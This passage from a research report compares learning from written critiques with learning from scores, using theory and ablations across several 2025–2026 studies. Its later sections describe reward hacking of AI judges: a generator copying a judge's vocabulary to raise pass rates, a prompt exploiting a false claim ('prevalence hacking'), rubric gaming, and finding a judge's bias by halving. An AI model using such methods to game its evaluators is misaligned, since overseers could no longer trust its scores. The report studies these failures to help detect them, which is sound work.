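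Li and colleagues tested the prediction on a version of Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden sequence of colours. The sequence had three positions, and increasing the palette from 3 colours to 20 raised the number of candidates from 9 to 60. When the feedback gave only contradictions, the average number of candidates tested rose from 9 to 51 and the success rate fell from 100% to 74%. When the feedback named requirements, the average rose from 4 to 18 and the success rate stayed at 99% or above.

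It clearly helped to name the fault, but the number of tests still more than quadrupled, even though *K*/*p* does not include the length of the list. The likely reason is that *p* fell. The feedback confirms a position's colour only when a guess gets it right, which happens less often with a larger palette.

### When text is no harder to learn from than reward

The examples use feedback that was chosen to be helpful. Xu and colleagues also prove a general result, Proposition 1, for feedback that they call discriminative. Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses imply different rewards for an attempt, the feedback on that attempt lets the verifier tell them apart. The verifier's margin has to keep pace with the difference in reward. Formally, there must be a constant *C* such that, for every attempt *a* and every alternative hypothesis *η*′,

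(*r*(*a*; *η*) − *r*(*a*; *η*′))² ≤ *C* × ( E[ℓ(*a*, *o*, *η*′)] − *m*(*a*) )

where the feedback arrives as if *η* were true. Under this condition, the transfer eluder dimension, with the verifier's penalties multiplied by *C*, is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for learning from rewards.

The proof starts with the longest sequence of attempts in which each is informative under the text feedback. For each attempt, some pair of hypotheses fits the earlier feedback equally well but implies different rewards for that attempt. Because the feedback is discriminative, such a pair must also imply nearly the same rewards for the earlier attempts. Each attempt would therefore also be informative to a learner that saw only rewards, so the longest informative sequence for that learner is at least as long.

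A critique that includes the score meets the condition, provided the learner can extract the score from it. Adding an explanation to a score therefore can't make the problem harder by this measure, but replacing the score with an explanation can. For example, if an essay's reward depends on its argument and the critic comments only on spelling, the comments will never help the learner choose between two hypotheses about what makes a good argument.

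The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Feedback that names the best action, whatever the learner tried, doesn't show how good the attempt was, so it isn't discriminative. The transfer eluder dimension can then be infinite, even though the learner only has to follow the feedback. So a small dimension shows that a problem is easy for an ideal learner, but a large one doesn't show that it is hard. A separate counting argument is needed to show that the 100,000 for pass or fail is a real obstacle.

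### HELiX

To show that a learner can reach this speed, Xu and colleagues designed HELiX, an algorithm that works by eliminating hypotheses. It starts with all the hypotheses and a random action. Each later round has four steps.

1. Read the feedback on the last action.
2. Drop every hypothesis whose average penalty so far exceeds the lowest average by more than a set tolerance.
3. Check whether some action is the best one under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it.
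4. Otherwise, find the remaining hypothesis that implies the highest reward for its best action, and take that action.

Step 4 follows the same principle as UCB1, optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner earns a high reward if the optimistic hypothesis is right, and the feedback will tend to show that it is wrong if it is not. Step 3 adds a check for consensus. Without it, an optimistic learner could keep exploring for no benefit when the feedback has identified the best action but not its exact reward.

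In ordinary prompting, a model reads the history and writes its next attempt, which resembles picking one hypothesis that fits the feedback well and acting on it. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this greedy method has no general guarantee, because it doesn't make the learner test other hypotheses.

For HELiX they prove that regret grows no faster than the order of

*T*^(3/4) × (log *N*)^(1/4) × √*d*

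where *d* is the transfer eluder dimension and *N* is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. The number of hypotheses has little effect. With 100,000 of them, the middle factor is less than 2.

Standard regret bounds for learning from rewards grow as *T*^(1/2) rather than *T*^(3/4). After 10,000 rounds, *T*^(1/2) is 100 and *T*^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.01 and 0.1 per round. The difference comes from the tolerance in step 2, *β*, which is the extra total penalty a hypothesis may collect before HELiX drops it. The proof bounds regret by about √(*d* × *β* × *T*), and *β* must be large enough that a run of bad luck doesn't eliminate the true hypothesis. Xu and colleagues assume only that penalties lie between 0 and 1, so the random part of a sum of *T* penalties can be as large as √*T*. Setting *β* to √*T*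 gives a bound of √*d* × *T*^(3/4). When the penalty is a squared prediction error, random variation is easier to control, so *β* can stay almost constant and the bound grows at the usual *T*^(1/2) rate.

The rate is slower because the analysis assumes almost nothing about how the learner reads text. This matters little when the difference in dimension is large. If *d* is 50 for the position of the first error and 100,000 for pass or fail, the bound for text stays lower until about four million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

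But neither bound is much use for the short loops in which language models usually work. Regret cannot exceed *T*, yet with *d* = 50 the formula gives a number larger than *T* for the first 2,500 rounds. The counting in the reasoning example is a better guide to what happens in ten or twenty attempts.

### The assumptions and what fails without them

The guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, the learner interprets the feedback correctly, and the feedback is unbiased.

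If the true hypothesis is missing, HELiX keeps the ones that fit best. It removes hypotheses but never adds any, so once the remaining ones agree on an action, the learner takes that action in every later round, even if it is wrong. A language model generates its own hypotheses, so this failure occurs when it never generates the right one. The learner also has to know what reward each hypothesis implies. If its estimates are off by up to *δ*, the bound grows by an amount proportional to *δ* × *T*.

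Occasional misreadings of the feedback do little harm if they average out. Systematic misreadings add a term to the regret bound that grows with every round, at a rate of order √Δ for a verifier whose average error is Δ. Li and colleagues show the practical damage in RecMovie, the film recommendation task from LLF-Bench. Their contradiction-only learner found an acceptable list of films at some point in 57% of runs when fixed rules detected contradictions in the feedback, but in only 21% when Qwen3-4B did. Qwen3-4B is a small model, and a current frontier model would probably misread much less.

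Feedback is unbiased if, on average, no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one, where "true" means correct by the evaluator's own standard, faults included. Unbiased feedback can still be wrong occasionally. An explanation rules out many hypotheses at once, so a biased explanation can rule out the right one just as quickly. Suppose a critic always places the first error one step too late. If the learner's mistake is at step 3, the critic points to step 4. The learner concludes that step 3 is right, eliminates the true chain after a single comment, and searches step 4 in vain. With only pass or fail, it would have found the true chain, though slowly.

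A learner can protect itself by testing an explanation before relying on it. In another RecMovie experiment, Li and colleagues replaced half of the requirements that the learner extracted from the feedback with false ones. Success fell from 90% to 60% for the learner that tested each requirement before adopting it, and from 23% to 8% for the best version that adopted requirements immediately. Testing worked because the learner could still detect contradictions reliably, which gave it a second source of information to check the requirements against.

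*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which studies how to choose a language model for a user, reaches a milder conclusion about misleading text. In its analysis, each unit of misleading language raises the bound on regret by at most one unit. But CUPID uses language to adjust a standard UCB learner that also works without it, whereas HELiX learns from language alone. The units also add up, so the damage still grows if a critic misleads in every round.

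### Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues also tested a practical version of HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. No program can list every hypothesis, so the model writes a few candidate explanations of the history (three in the runs whose cost they report) and proposes an action for each. In response to a further prompt, it scores every action under every explanation. If one action gets the top score under every explanation, the program takes it. Otherwise, the program takes the action with the highest single score.

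In Battleship, the learner had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships, and after each shot it received the result and a map of its hits and misses. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares, using numbers that showed how many mines were adjacent. Both games had a hidden points system. The baseline was the same model with ordinary step-by-step prompting, which produced one explanation and one action per turn.

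HELiX scored higher than the baseline in both games, and much higher in Minesweeper. It also used about four times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Extra computation can't explain the whole gain, because a version without the consensus check used even more tokens than the full algorithm and did worse.

The researchers also checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates in 96% of turns. This is encouraging for the assumptions, although a small grid with known rules allows far fewer possible explanations than an essay or a research problem does.

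The learners in these experiments used different algorithms but received the same descriptions of the game. None received only the points, so the results don't show that language taught the model faster than scores would have. In Battleship, the learner could also have worked out much of its score from the feedback, because a hit that didn't sink a ship was worth half a point.

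## Experiments that change only the feedback

Researchers can find out what an explanation adds to a score by running the same loop twice, with the same task, generator and evaluator, and removing the explanation from one run. This is called an ablation. In most of the ablations below, the generator rewrites a program or a prompt, and the evaluator's score both appears in the generator's prompt and determines which candidates the search keeps. The search still selects by score when the explanation is removed, so even a run without explanations benefits from picking the best of many candidates.

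### Removing the judge's comments

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADE, a loop for tasks where no program can calculate a score. One model splits the user's request into requirements that are easy to check, such as whether a chart has a title. A judge, GPT-4o, marks each requirement as met or unmet and writes comments on what is missing. The score is the share of requirements met. The loop runs for three rounds and keeps four candidates at a time. In each round, the better half serve as examples for new candidates.

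The ablation used MatPlotBench, in which a model writes code to draw a chart and earns up to 100 points for its similarity to a reference chart. MADE averaged 59.85 with scores and comments, and 54.30 when the generator received only the scores. A single attempt by GPT-4.1 mini averaged 46.20, so more than half of the gain remained without any text. (The baseline may not match exactly, because the description of the set-up names a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the generator in all experiments.)

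Zhao and colleagues report no repeat runs, so some of the 5.55-point difference could be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the same judge writes the comments and gives the final scores. A generator that reads these comments may learn to make charts that this judge scores highly, and the final score can't distinguish that from a real improvement in the charts. The judge's scores stayed stable when the researchers added noise to the images, but a judge with stable scores can still consistently miss certain flaws.

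*JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring results with a reward hidden from both the judge and the generator. Its agent shops in WebShop, a simulated online store with over a million products, and earns up to 1 point for buying an item that matches a request. The generator, GPT-5.5, rewrites the program that controls the agent. The judge reads the record of each shopping trip, estimates the reward, and writes a critique explaining what failed, why, and how to fix it. In the ablation, the generator received the estimate without the critique.

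For each condition, the researchers ran five independent searches of 40 rounds on 500 shopping tasks, then tested the final programs on 500 held-out tasks. The table gives the average reward and its standard deviation across the five searches.

| Feedback | Tasks used in the search | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score and written diagnosis | 0.698 ± 0.073 | 0.687 ± 0.061 |
| Score only | 0.658 ± 0.022 | 0.661 ± 0.018 |

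The condition with text did better in both columns, but only by about 1.2 and 0.9 standard errors, so the differences could easily be chance. Teng and colleagues also call the gain uncertain. In their main series of experiments, the condition with text averaged 0.780, which is 0.08 away from its average here. Each average comes from five searches with the same kind of feedback, yet the gap between them is twice the difference between text and no text.

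The generator normally reads the records of the shopping trips as well as the judge's feedback, and the score-only condition appears to have kept those records. If so, the experiment measures what the judge's diagnosis adds to the scores and records, and a strong coding model can often make that diagnosis itself.

The quality of the judge mattered much more than its text. The judge is a program that the researchers had improved on clothing purchases with known rewards before using it on other products. With the unimproved judge, the search reached a reward of only 0.281. When they had improved the judge's prompt but not its code, the search reached 0.551. Both judges gave written feedback as well as scores, but led to worse results than the best judge's scores alone. A more accurate score helped even without text. The best judge's code includes a step that corrects its first estimate of the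 reward, and this step raised the held-out result of the score-only searches from 0.612 to 0.661, a gain of about three times the standard error.

### Summaries and full traces

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the value of the trace directly in *Meta-Harness*. A harness is the code around a language model that controls what the model sees, for example by looking up similar examples and building the prompt. In their system, a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6) writes new harnesses for another model, whose weights stay fixed. The ablation used three text classification datasets, including one where the model must choose which of 215 criminal charges fits a case description.

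In every condition, the agent could read the code and scores of earlier harnesses. In one condition it also received summaries written by a language model, and in another it could search the full execution traces, including every prompt and reply.

| Available to the agent besides code | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Candidates above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
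| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

A search produced 40 candidates. The baseline is the same classifier without examples in its prompt. With full traces, the median harness did better than the best harness from either other condition.

The effect is large, but it seems to come from one search per condition, and the 40 candidates in a search are not independent because they build on each other. The accuracies were also measured on examples that the agent could study during the search. On held-out examples, the harness that Lee and colleagues selected from the full-trace search reached 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. That test did not include the other two conditions, so it's unclear how much of the gap between conditions would transfer to new examples.

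The summaries did not help, but there is little evidence that they did harm. They raised the median by 0.3 points and lowered the best result by 2.6, but each condition had only one search, so either difference could be due to chance.

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) reports what looks like a replication. Its system also uses a coding agent to write harnesses, but optimises accuracy, safety and cost together. In text classification, the paper reports a best accuracy of 41.0% with scores, 34.9% with scores and a summary, and 57.0% with full traces.

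These numbers should not count as independent evidence. Two of them are within 0.3 points of the best accuracies in *Meta-Harness*, and the third equals its median accuracy with summaries. They also don't fit the experiment they supposedly describe. The search set had 50 examples, so a harness's accuracy on it should be a multiple of 2%. Elsewhere in the paper, the full system averages 73% on the same task across 12 models, well above the 57% given here as the best result.

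In a broader ablation in the same paper, Mukherjee and Tanjim found almost no difference. They ran their search with full traces and again with only a single reward for each candidate, then tested the resulting harnesses on 17 sets of problems with up to 12 models. Average accuracy was 64.1% with traces and 63.9% without. Accuracy was higher with traces on ten sets and lower on seven, with differences of up to about ten points. The researchers argue that traces matter more for safety, where the scores were 0.781 with traces and 0.754 without. But the score was higher with traces on only one of the three safety sets, and slightly lower on the other two.

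One likely reason for the small difference is that their agent started with written notes on each type of problem, so it had less to learn from the traces. The notes list promising strategies and common failures from earlier runs, which the researchers say saves the agent from rediscovering them in the traces. The agent in *Meta-Harness* had only minimal instructions. Nobody has tested this explanation by removing the notes and the traces separately.

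### Why a summary can lose the fault

A summary of a trace can't contain more evidence about the run than the trace does. It can make the evidence easier to use, but its writer has to decide what is important before anyone knows where the fault is.

Suppose a harness that sorts criminal cases often records "fraud" when the right answer is "theft". A model summarising the failures may write that the classifier confuses the two charges, and the next harness will then include a paragraph on the difference between them. But the traces might show that the classifier answered "theft" every time and then mentioned fraud as an alternative, and that the harness recorded the last charge in the reply. Changing one line of code would fix this. The summary described the wrong answers correctly but omitted the detail needed to find the fault.

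Lee and colleagues say summaries failed to help because of this kind of loss. A decision the harness makes early in a run can cause an error many steps later, and a short account of the error may omit that decision. Comparing several runs can also reveal something that separate summaries would miss. In a test on programming tasks, the agent's first two candidates both did worse than the harness they started from. Each combined a different repair to the code with similar changes to the prompt. The agent identified the prompt changes as the likely cause, separated them from the repairs, and later moved to a safer kind of edit that produced the best harness of the search.

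The disadvantage of raw traces is their size. In the largest setting in *Meta-Harness*, a single evaluation can produce 10 million tokens. The agent uses search commands to find relevant files and never reads the whole output. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. The researchers think this approach only became practical with the coding agents of early 2026.

A weaker model might do better with a summary. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that summaries helped models in simple search tasks, but the history in those tasks was a list of queries and results, not a chain of steps with an error hidden in one of them.

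### Short feedback that keeps the location

Short feedback can still show which change had which effect. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, tested such feedback on programs that search a collection of documents and rank the results. After each edit, their system lists the functions and constants that changed and records how each measurement changed. An entry might show that after an edit to the retrieval function, the program found more relevant documents but used more tokens. Ordinary code computes these entries, so they contain no model's opinion about why the result changed.

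The generator was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that can run locally. The ablation covered three datasets with three searches each, and the generator had 100 attempts per search. The measure is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. All figures come from held-out questions.

| Feedback | Biology | Programming | Theorems | Average |
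|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs and overall scores | 0.581 | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.358 |
| Several separate measurements added | 0.635 | 0.208 | 0.302 | 0.382 |
| Changed components added as well | 0.613 | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.403 |

About half of the average gain came from adding more numbers to the feedback, such as how many relevant documents the first stage found and how many tokens each question used. The other half came from linking those numbers to the parts of the program that had changed. The pattern was less consistent in individual datasets, where linking appeared to hurt in biology and only its gain in programming was large compared with the spread between searches.

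The full method averaged 0.346 across all twelve datasets in the collection, compared with 0.323 for the same search without the record, and it did better on nine of them. On ten datasets it reached the other method's final score, after a median of 31 of the 100 attempts.

The record helps only when a problem has more than one goal to separate. It made almost no difference on packing circles into a square, a geometry problem with a single score (2.617 against 2.619). On a signal-processing problem, where removing more noise makes a filter slower to respond to real changes, the record raised the average score from 0.651 to 0.698.

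More informative feedback also made the search better at improving what the objective measured, at the expense of what it didn't. When the objective was ranking quality alone, the programs found with the record used about 71,800 tokens per question, compared with 53,700 for those found without it. When Lin and colleagues included token use in the objective, the programs found with the record performed slightly better and used 11% fewer tokens than those found without it.

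### Correct feedback that the model does not use

Outside feedback can correctly identify a model's mistake and still have no effect. *Feedback Friction* (2025) names this resistance in its title. The study ruled out three possible causes: the model's confidence in its answer, its familiarity with the data, and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly. The cause remains unknown, and the study suggests training models specifically to incorporate feedback.

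*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well a large and a small model revised faulty responses with and without a user's complaint. A judge checked whether each revision had fixed the issue.

| Model and data | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Large, artificial faults | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small, artificial faults | 42.7% | 77.9% |
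| Large, naturalistic cases | 70% | 89% |
| Small, naturalistic cases | 26% | 53% |

The complaint helped in every row, and it helped the small model most. This agrees with the earlier calculation that an explanation saves little when a model can nearly do the task already. But the small model still failed to fix 47% of the naturalistic cases after receiving the complaint. In some of these cases, it may have accepted the complaint but lacked the skill to act on it. The experiment has no condition with a bare score, so it shows only how much a complaint helps compared with no feedback.

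This makes the other ablations harder to interpret. If removing the text barely changes the result, the text may have contained little new information, or the generator may not have used it. The researchers can't tell which from the final score alone. They would have to check whether each new attempt included the change suggested in the feedback.

### Wrong critiques

A critique can also be wrong. Teng and colleagues give an example from a judge with fixed criteria that they compared with their own judge. A customer wanted an ivory and blue rug, 2 feet 3 inches by 6 feet, for less than $130. The agent bought a rug for $100 that matched except for its size, which was 2 by 8 feet. The judge correctly noted the size problem but also raised a concern about the price, which was within the customer's limit. A generator that follows this critique may spend its next revision on a requirement that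 the program already meets. The judge's score was also wrong, at 0.32 when the true reward was 0.83, but the generator could not have picked up the mistaken concern about price from the score alone.

Wrong feedback does not always lower performance. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies prompt optimisers that treat written feedback as a gradient. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. If written feedback worked the same way, feedback based on wrong answers should make the prompt worse.

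The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. In each of ten rounds, the model answered three training questions, received feedback, and rewrote its own instructions. The feedback was based on a correct answer key in some trials, a wrong key in others, and no key in the rest. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on held-out questions using the final instructions.

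Wrong keys caused no significant loss on any of the three problem sets. Leaving out the key caused a significant loss only on Web of Lies, and only when each new prompt automatically replaced the old one. The versions with automatic replacement had 30 trials per condition, which gave a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. The versions that used a validation test to choose between prompts had only five, which gave a 12% chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large loss in the automatic versions, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed.

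Melcer and colleagues suggest that the optimiser mostly learns general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit. These habits help regardless of which answer the key marks as correct. Asking the model to improve its prompt without training data also raised accuracy in science and arithmetic, although feedback often raised it further.

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies shows how a false critique can raise accuracy. In these puzzles, the model has to decide whether each of three characters is telling the truth, and sometimes the right answer is "unknown". In this trial, the critiques came from the same model, given a different prompt and no answer key.

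1. The generator answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle.
2. The critic wrote that all three were telling the truth. This was false, because one of them really was impossible to determine.
3. The next step turned the criticism into a general claim that such puzzles always have definite answers.
4. The optimiser added this claim to the prompt, with an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely.

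Accuracy rose because "unknown" is rarely the right answer, and the model gives it too often. The researchers call this trick prevalence hacking. When they tested the prompt's eight sections separately, the section about "unknown" stood out for its effect on accuracy. Feedback based on the true answers usually led to milder advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown", and the model often still gave up early.

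This is a mild case of reward hacking, as this report uses the term. The prompt raises accuracy, the proxy, partly because it includes a false claim about the puzzles. The held-out test did not reveal this because "unknown" was rare there too, but a test with more undetermined characters would have revealed it.

The same habit may explain why a wrong key did less harm than no key in Web of Lies. The wrong keys contained random answers, and a random answer for three characters is almost never "unknown" for all of them. So even a wrong key would usually show the model that it had said "unknown" too often.

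A follow-up experiment found another source of improvement that doesn't depend on the critique being right. When the optimiser wrote five new prompts per round and kept the one with the best validation accuracy, it beat automatic replacement (p = 0.0014). With only one new prompt per round, the validation test made no significant difference. Much of the gain came from using validation accuracy to choose among several ideas supplied by the critiques.

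These results concern general instructions for many questions. The content of a critique probably matters more when a model has to fix a single answer, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where a step-by-step critique worked far better than the word "incorrect".

### GEPA and reinforcement learning

The best-known result in favour of written feedback comes from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a prompt optimiser. It runs a system on some examples, collects the reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and has a language model write a description of what went wrong. The model then proposes a new prompt, which GEPA tests. GEPA keeps a set of prompts that do well on different examples, rather than only the one with the best average, and combines their lessons.

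The paper compares GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question, scores them, and changes the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. GEPA learned much faster and finished with higher scores, even though GRPO used 24,000 runs. The comparison helps someone choose between the two methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of text.

GRPO and GEPA differ in what they change as well as in the feedback they use. GRPO adjusts a very large number of weights in small steps. GEPA changes a few paragraphs of instructions, using a model that has already learned a great deal about what good instructions look like. One added sentence, such as a reminder to check the units, can change the system's behaviour on every question at once. A prompt optimiser that received only scores, such as OPRO, would have the same advantage.

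GEPA also uses scores to decide which prompts to keep. A controlled test would run GEPA twice with the same model, examples and selection rule, but remove the traces and written diagnoses from one run.

The paper's other main comparison comes closer to changing only the feedback, because MIPROv2 also improves prompts without changing weights. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat it by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on the 2025 AIME. But MIPROv2 selects its instructions with a statistical model, so the search method changes along with the feedback.

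GEPA's advantage also depends on the task. In the text classification experiment in *Meta-Harness*, its median candidate reached 32.6% and its best reached 40.2%. Independent attempts without feedback had a median of 34.0% and a best of 44.2%. OpenEvolve, which works mainly from past programs and their scores, had a median of 39.1%. These methods also differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show that GEPA's text did harm, only that written reflection doesn't guarantee a better search.

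### Controlled results

The table lists the experiments that changed the feedback and kept the rest of the loop the same. It leaves out the summary experiment in *MoMHa* because its figures are doubtful.

| Experiment | Change in the feedback | Result | Repeats | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, charts | Comments added to scores | 54.3 to 59.9 points | None reported | Comments named unmet requirements; the same judge awarded the final points |
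| Teng and colleagues, shopping | Diagnosis added to scores | 0.661 to 0.687, held-out | 5 searches each | Gain within chance; the generator probably had traces in both conditions |
| Lee and colleagues, classification | Summaries added to scores | Median 34.6% to 34.9% | None reported | No clear benefit |
| Lee and colleagues, classification | Full traces added to scores | Median 34.6% to 50.0% | None reported | A strong coding agent could search the traces |
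| Mukherjee and Tanjim, 17 problem sets | Full traces added to scores | 63.9% to 64.1% | None reported | The agent already had notes on common failures |
| Lin and colleagues, document ranking | Separate measurements added | 0.358 to 0.382, held-out | 3 searches per dataset | Programs had several stages |
| Lin and colleagues, document ranking | Changed components added | 0.382 to 0.403, held-out | 3 searches per dataset | Helped on two of three datasets; no gain on a separate problem with one score |
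| Melcer and colleagues, prompts | Correct answer key replaced by a wrong one | No significant loss, held-out | 30 or 5 trials each | General habits explained much of the gain |

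## What feedback reveals about the evaluator

A generator that learns quickly from feedback is learning what the evaluator rewards. The worry about explanatory feedback can be put as a short argument:

1. Feedback reflects the evaluator's proxy, not the designer's goal.
2. More informative feedback lets the generator work out in fewer attempts what earns a high score.
3. Some of what earns a high score is not what the designer wants.
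4. More informative feedback therefore also lets the generator discover the difference in fewer attempts.

Step 4 doesn't follow in every case. Feedback can reveal a lot about the parts of the proxy that match the goal and nothing about the rest. If a critic points out that a median function mishandles even-length lists, the generator can fix that real fault without learning where the test suite has gaps. Even a generator that has found a blind spot may do the task properly instead of exploiting it, especially if the proper solution is just as easy.

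Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes the evaluator errors that some possible output could exploit from those that a particular search finds. An explanation adds no errors to the evaluator, but it can change how soon the search reaches the existing ones. Wahi also shows that a gap between proxy and goal can be harmless. A judge who scores every essay exactly ten points too high still ranks every pair correctly, so there is nothing to exploit. The error becomes exploitable when it is larger for some outputs than for others.

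### A theory with one reward function

The theory that explains why critiques can teach faster than scores does not allow the proxy to differ from the goal. In Xu and colleagues' model, the same hidden hypothesis determines both the feedback and the reward, and therefore the regret.

Suppose the answer key for the chain of five reasoning steps has a mistake at step 3. A learner that receives corrections reproduces the mistaken chain after at most five failures, while a learner that receives only pass or fail may need 99,999. The first learner does much better by the theory's measure because it matches the key, even though this means it reaches a wrong answer much sooner.

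The extra *δ* × *T* term for a learner with inaccurate reward estimates could in principle represent the difference between the proxy and the goal, if we treat the proxy as an estimate of the goal. But *δ* is the largest error over all actions and hypotheses, so a single worthless attempt that gets full marks sets it to 1. The bound then allows the learner to lose the entire reward in every round. The added term is also the same for every kind of feedback, so it can't show whether explanations make the loss more likely than scores do.

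### Test cases and decision rules

Feedback can leak facts about particular test cases, such as their inputs and expected answers. It can also leak facts about the evaluator's decision rule, the criteria it applies to every case.

The execution trace in the median example leaks test cases, which lets a generator hard-code the answers. New cases expose the hard-coding, even if the same evaluator scores them. But a generator that learns the evaluator's decision rule can exploit it on new cases too. If a judge favours essays that end with a quotation, the generator can end every future essay with one and continue to be rewarded for it.

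Wahi describes a production system in which a change to a prompt raised the share of rationales that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model copy the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Testing more cases with the same judge would probably have confirmed the higher pass rate, whereas the separate measure of precision exposed the problem. The case shows that a system can exploit a judge's decision rule. It doesn't show whether a critique would have revealed that rule sooner than a score, because Wahi doesn't compare kinds of feedback here.

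*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies reward hacking during training, shows a way to look for this kind of exploitation. The judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the model's responses to a set of new test scenarios. A high score from the training judge and a much lower one from the stronger judge suggest that the model has learned to cater to the training judge. The stronger judge is also a model, so it can be wrong too.

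Adding a second judge doesn't help if both judges use the same incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its untrained version when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the responses without the rubric. A judge can apply every listed criterion correctly while the responses get worse on qualities the rubric omits, such as factual precision and conciseness.

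The table shows which checks would expose each kind of exploitation, assuming that every check uses new cases.

| What the generator exploits | Same judge, same rubric | Different judge, same rubric | Judge without the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular test cases | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The judge's errors in applying the rubric | Hidden | Exposed, unless both judges make the same errors | Exposed, unless the new judge has the same bias |
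| Qualities missing from the rubric | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed, if the judge notices them |

Some leaks reveal information about the test suite as a whole rather than about a single test case or a decision rule. For example, if a suite never includes an empty list, new cases from the same source would also omit it. A held-out test therefore needs cases from the situations in which people will use the program.

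### A judge with one bad habit

In a hypothetical example, a judge scores essays fairly, except that it adds one point for one of 64 surface features, such as a closing quotation or a numbered list. The generator can add or omit each feature, and is given the essay's score without any of them. How many attempts does it need to find the feature that earns the extra point?

| Method | Attempts needed | Information from the first attempt |
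|---|---|---|
| Test one feature at a time | Up to 63, about 32 on average | 0.1 bits |
| Test half of the remaining features together | 6 | 1 bit |
| Read a critique that names the feature | 1 | 6 bits |

Testing 64 features one at a time takes at most 63 attempts because, if all of those fail, only one feature is left. Halving the candidates takes six attempts because the first score rules out 32 features, the second rules out 16, and so on. The critique is therefore up to 63 times as fast as testing features one at a time, but only six times as fast as halving.

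Halving works in six attempts only if the scores have no noise. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation equal to the bonus, the generator must repeat each of the six tests about 23 times to have a 95% chance of getting them all right, which takes about 140 attempts in total.

The generator also has to think of halving and carry it out, and the models tested by Kwon and colleagues and by JafariRaviz and colleagues were poor at this kind of deliberate search. The critique's real advantage may therefore be larger than six to one. On the other hand, a model can guess that judges tend to like length or a confident tone and try those features first, which could reduce the advantage.

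A loop can exploit the bonus even if no one has identified it. Suppose one draft in ten ends with a quotation, and the bonus outweighs all other differences between drafts. A program that keeps the highest-scoring of ten drafts will then keep one with a quotation 65% of the time. As Wahi points out, preferring high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate on the evaluator's mistakes.

It is less certain that a real critic would name the feature. A judge that recognised a closing quotation as irrelevant would presumably not reward it. More likely, the judge would present the lack of a memorable closing quotation as a real flaw. This looks like any other criticism to the generator, and following it raises the score without improving the essay, even with no intent to cheat. The judge may also misdescribe what it rewards. If it favours long essays but writes that short ones lack depth, the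 critique partly hides its bias towards length.

Other blind spots are faults that the judge never penalises, such as invented references. If a fault is present but the critique doesn't mention it, that is evidence that the judge doesn't check for it. Suppose the generator initially assigns a 50% chance that the judge checks references, and assumes that a judge who checks them would mention an invented one half the time. After five essays with invented references and no mention of them in the critiques, the chance that the judge checks falls to 3%. This evidence is weaker if the judge reports only the most serious fault. Scores provide similar evidence, but the generator has to separate the effect of the references from the effects of everything else that changed between essays.

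### Copying a model from its explanations

Research on stealing machine-learning models has measured an effect similar to the one in the 64-feature example. Some services explain a model's output with a gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that an outsider can use these gradients to copy a model with far fewer queries than predictions alone would require.

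The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so a single gradient contains all the weights. Someone who sees only the numerical output needs about 64 queries to work out the weights of a model with 64 inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks based on explanations, reports that copying a network that reads handwritten digits to 95% accuracy took 10 queries that returned gradients, or 1,000 that returned only a label. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold.

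These results support step 2 of the argument, but a critique is a less reliable guide to a judge than a gradient is to a model. A gradient comes directly from the model's weights, whereas a judge's written reasons may not be the ones that determined its score. In addition, the experiments measured how quickly an outsider could copy the whole model, not how quickly a generator finds a judge's errors.

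### Counting the possible messages

Adaptive data analysis provides a mathematical theory of how test cases leak. The field studies what happens when people use the same data repeatedly and choose each new analysis based on earlier results.

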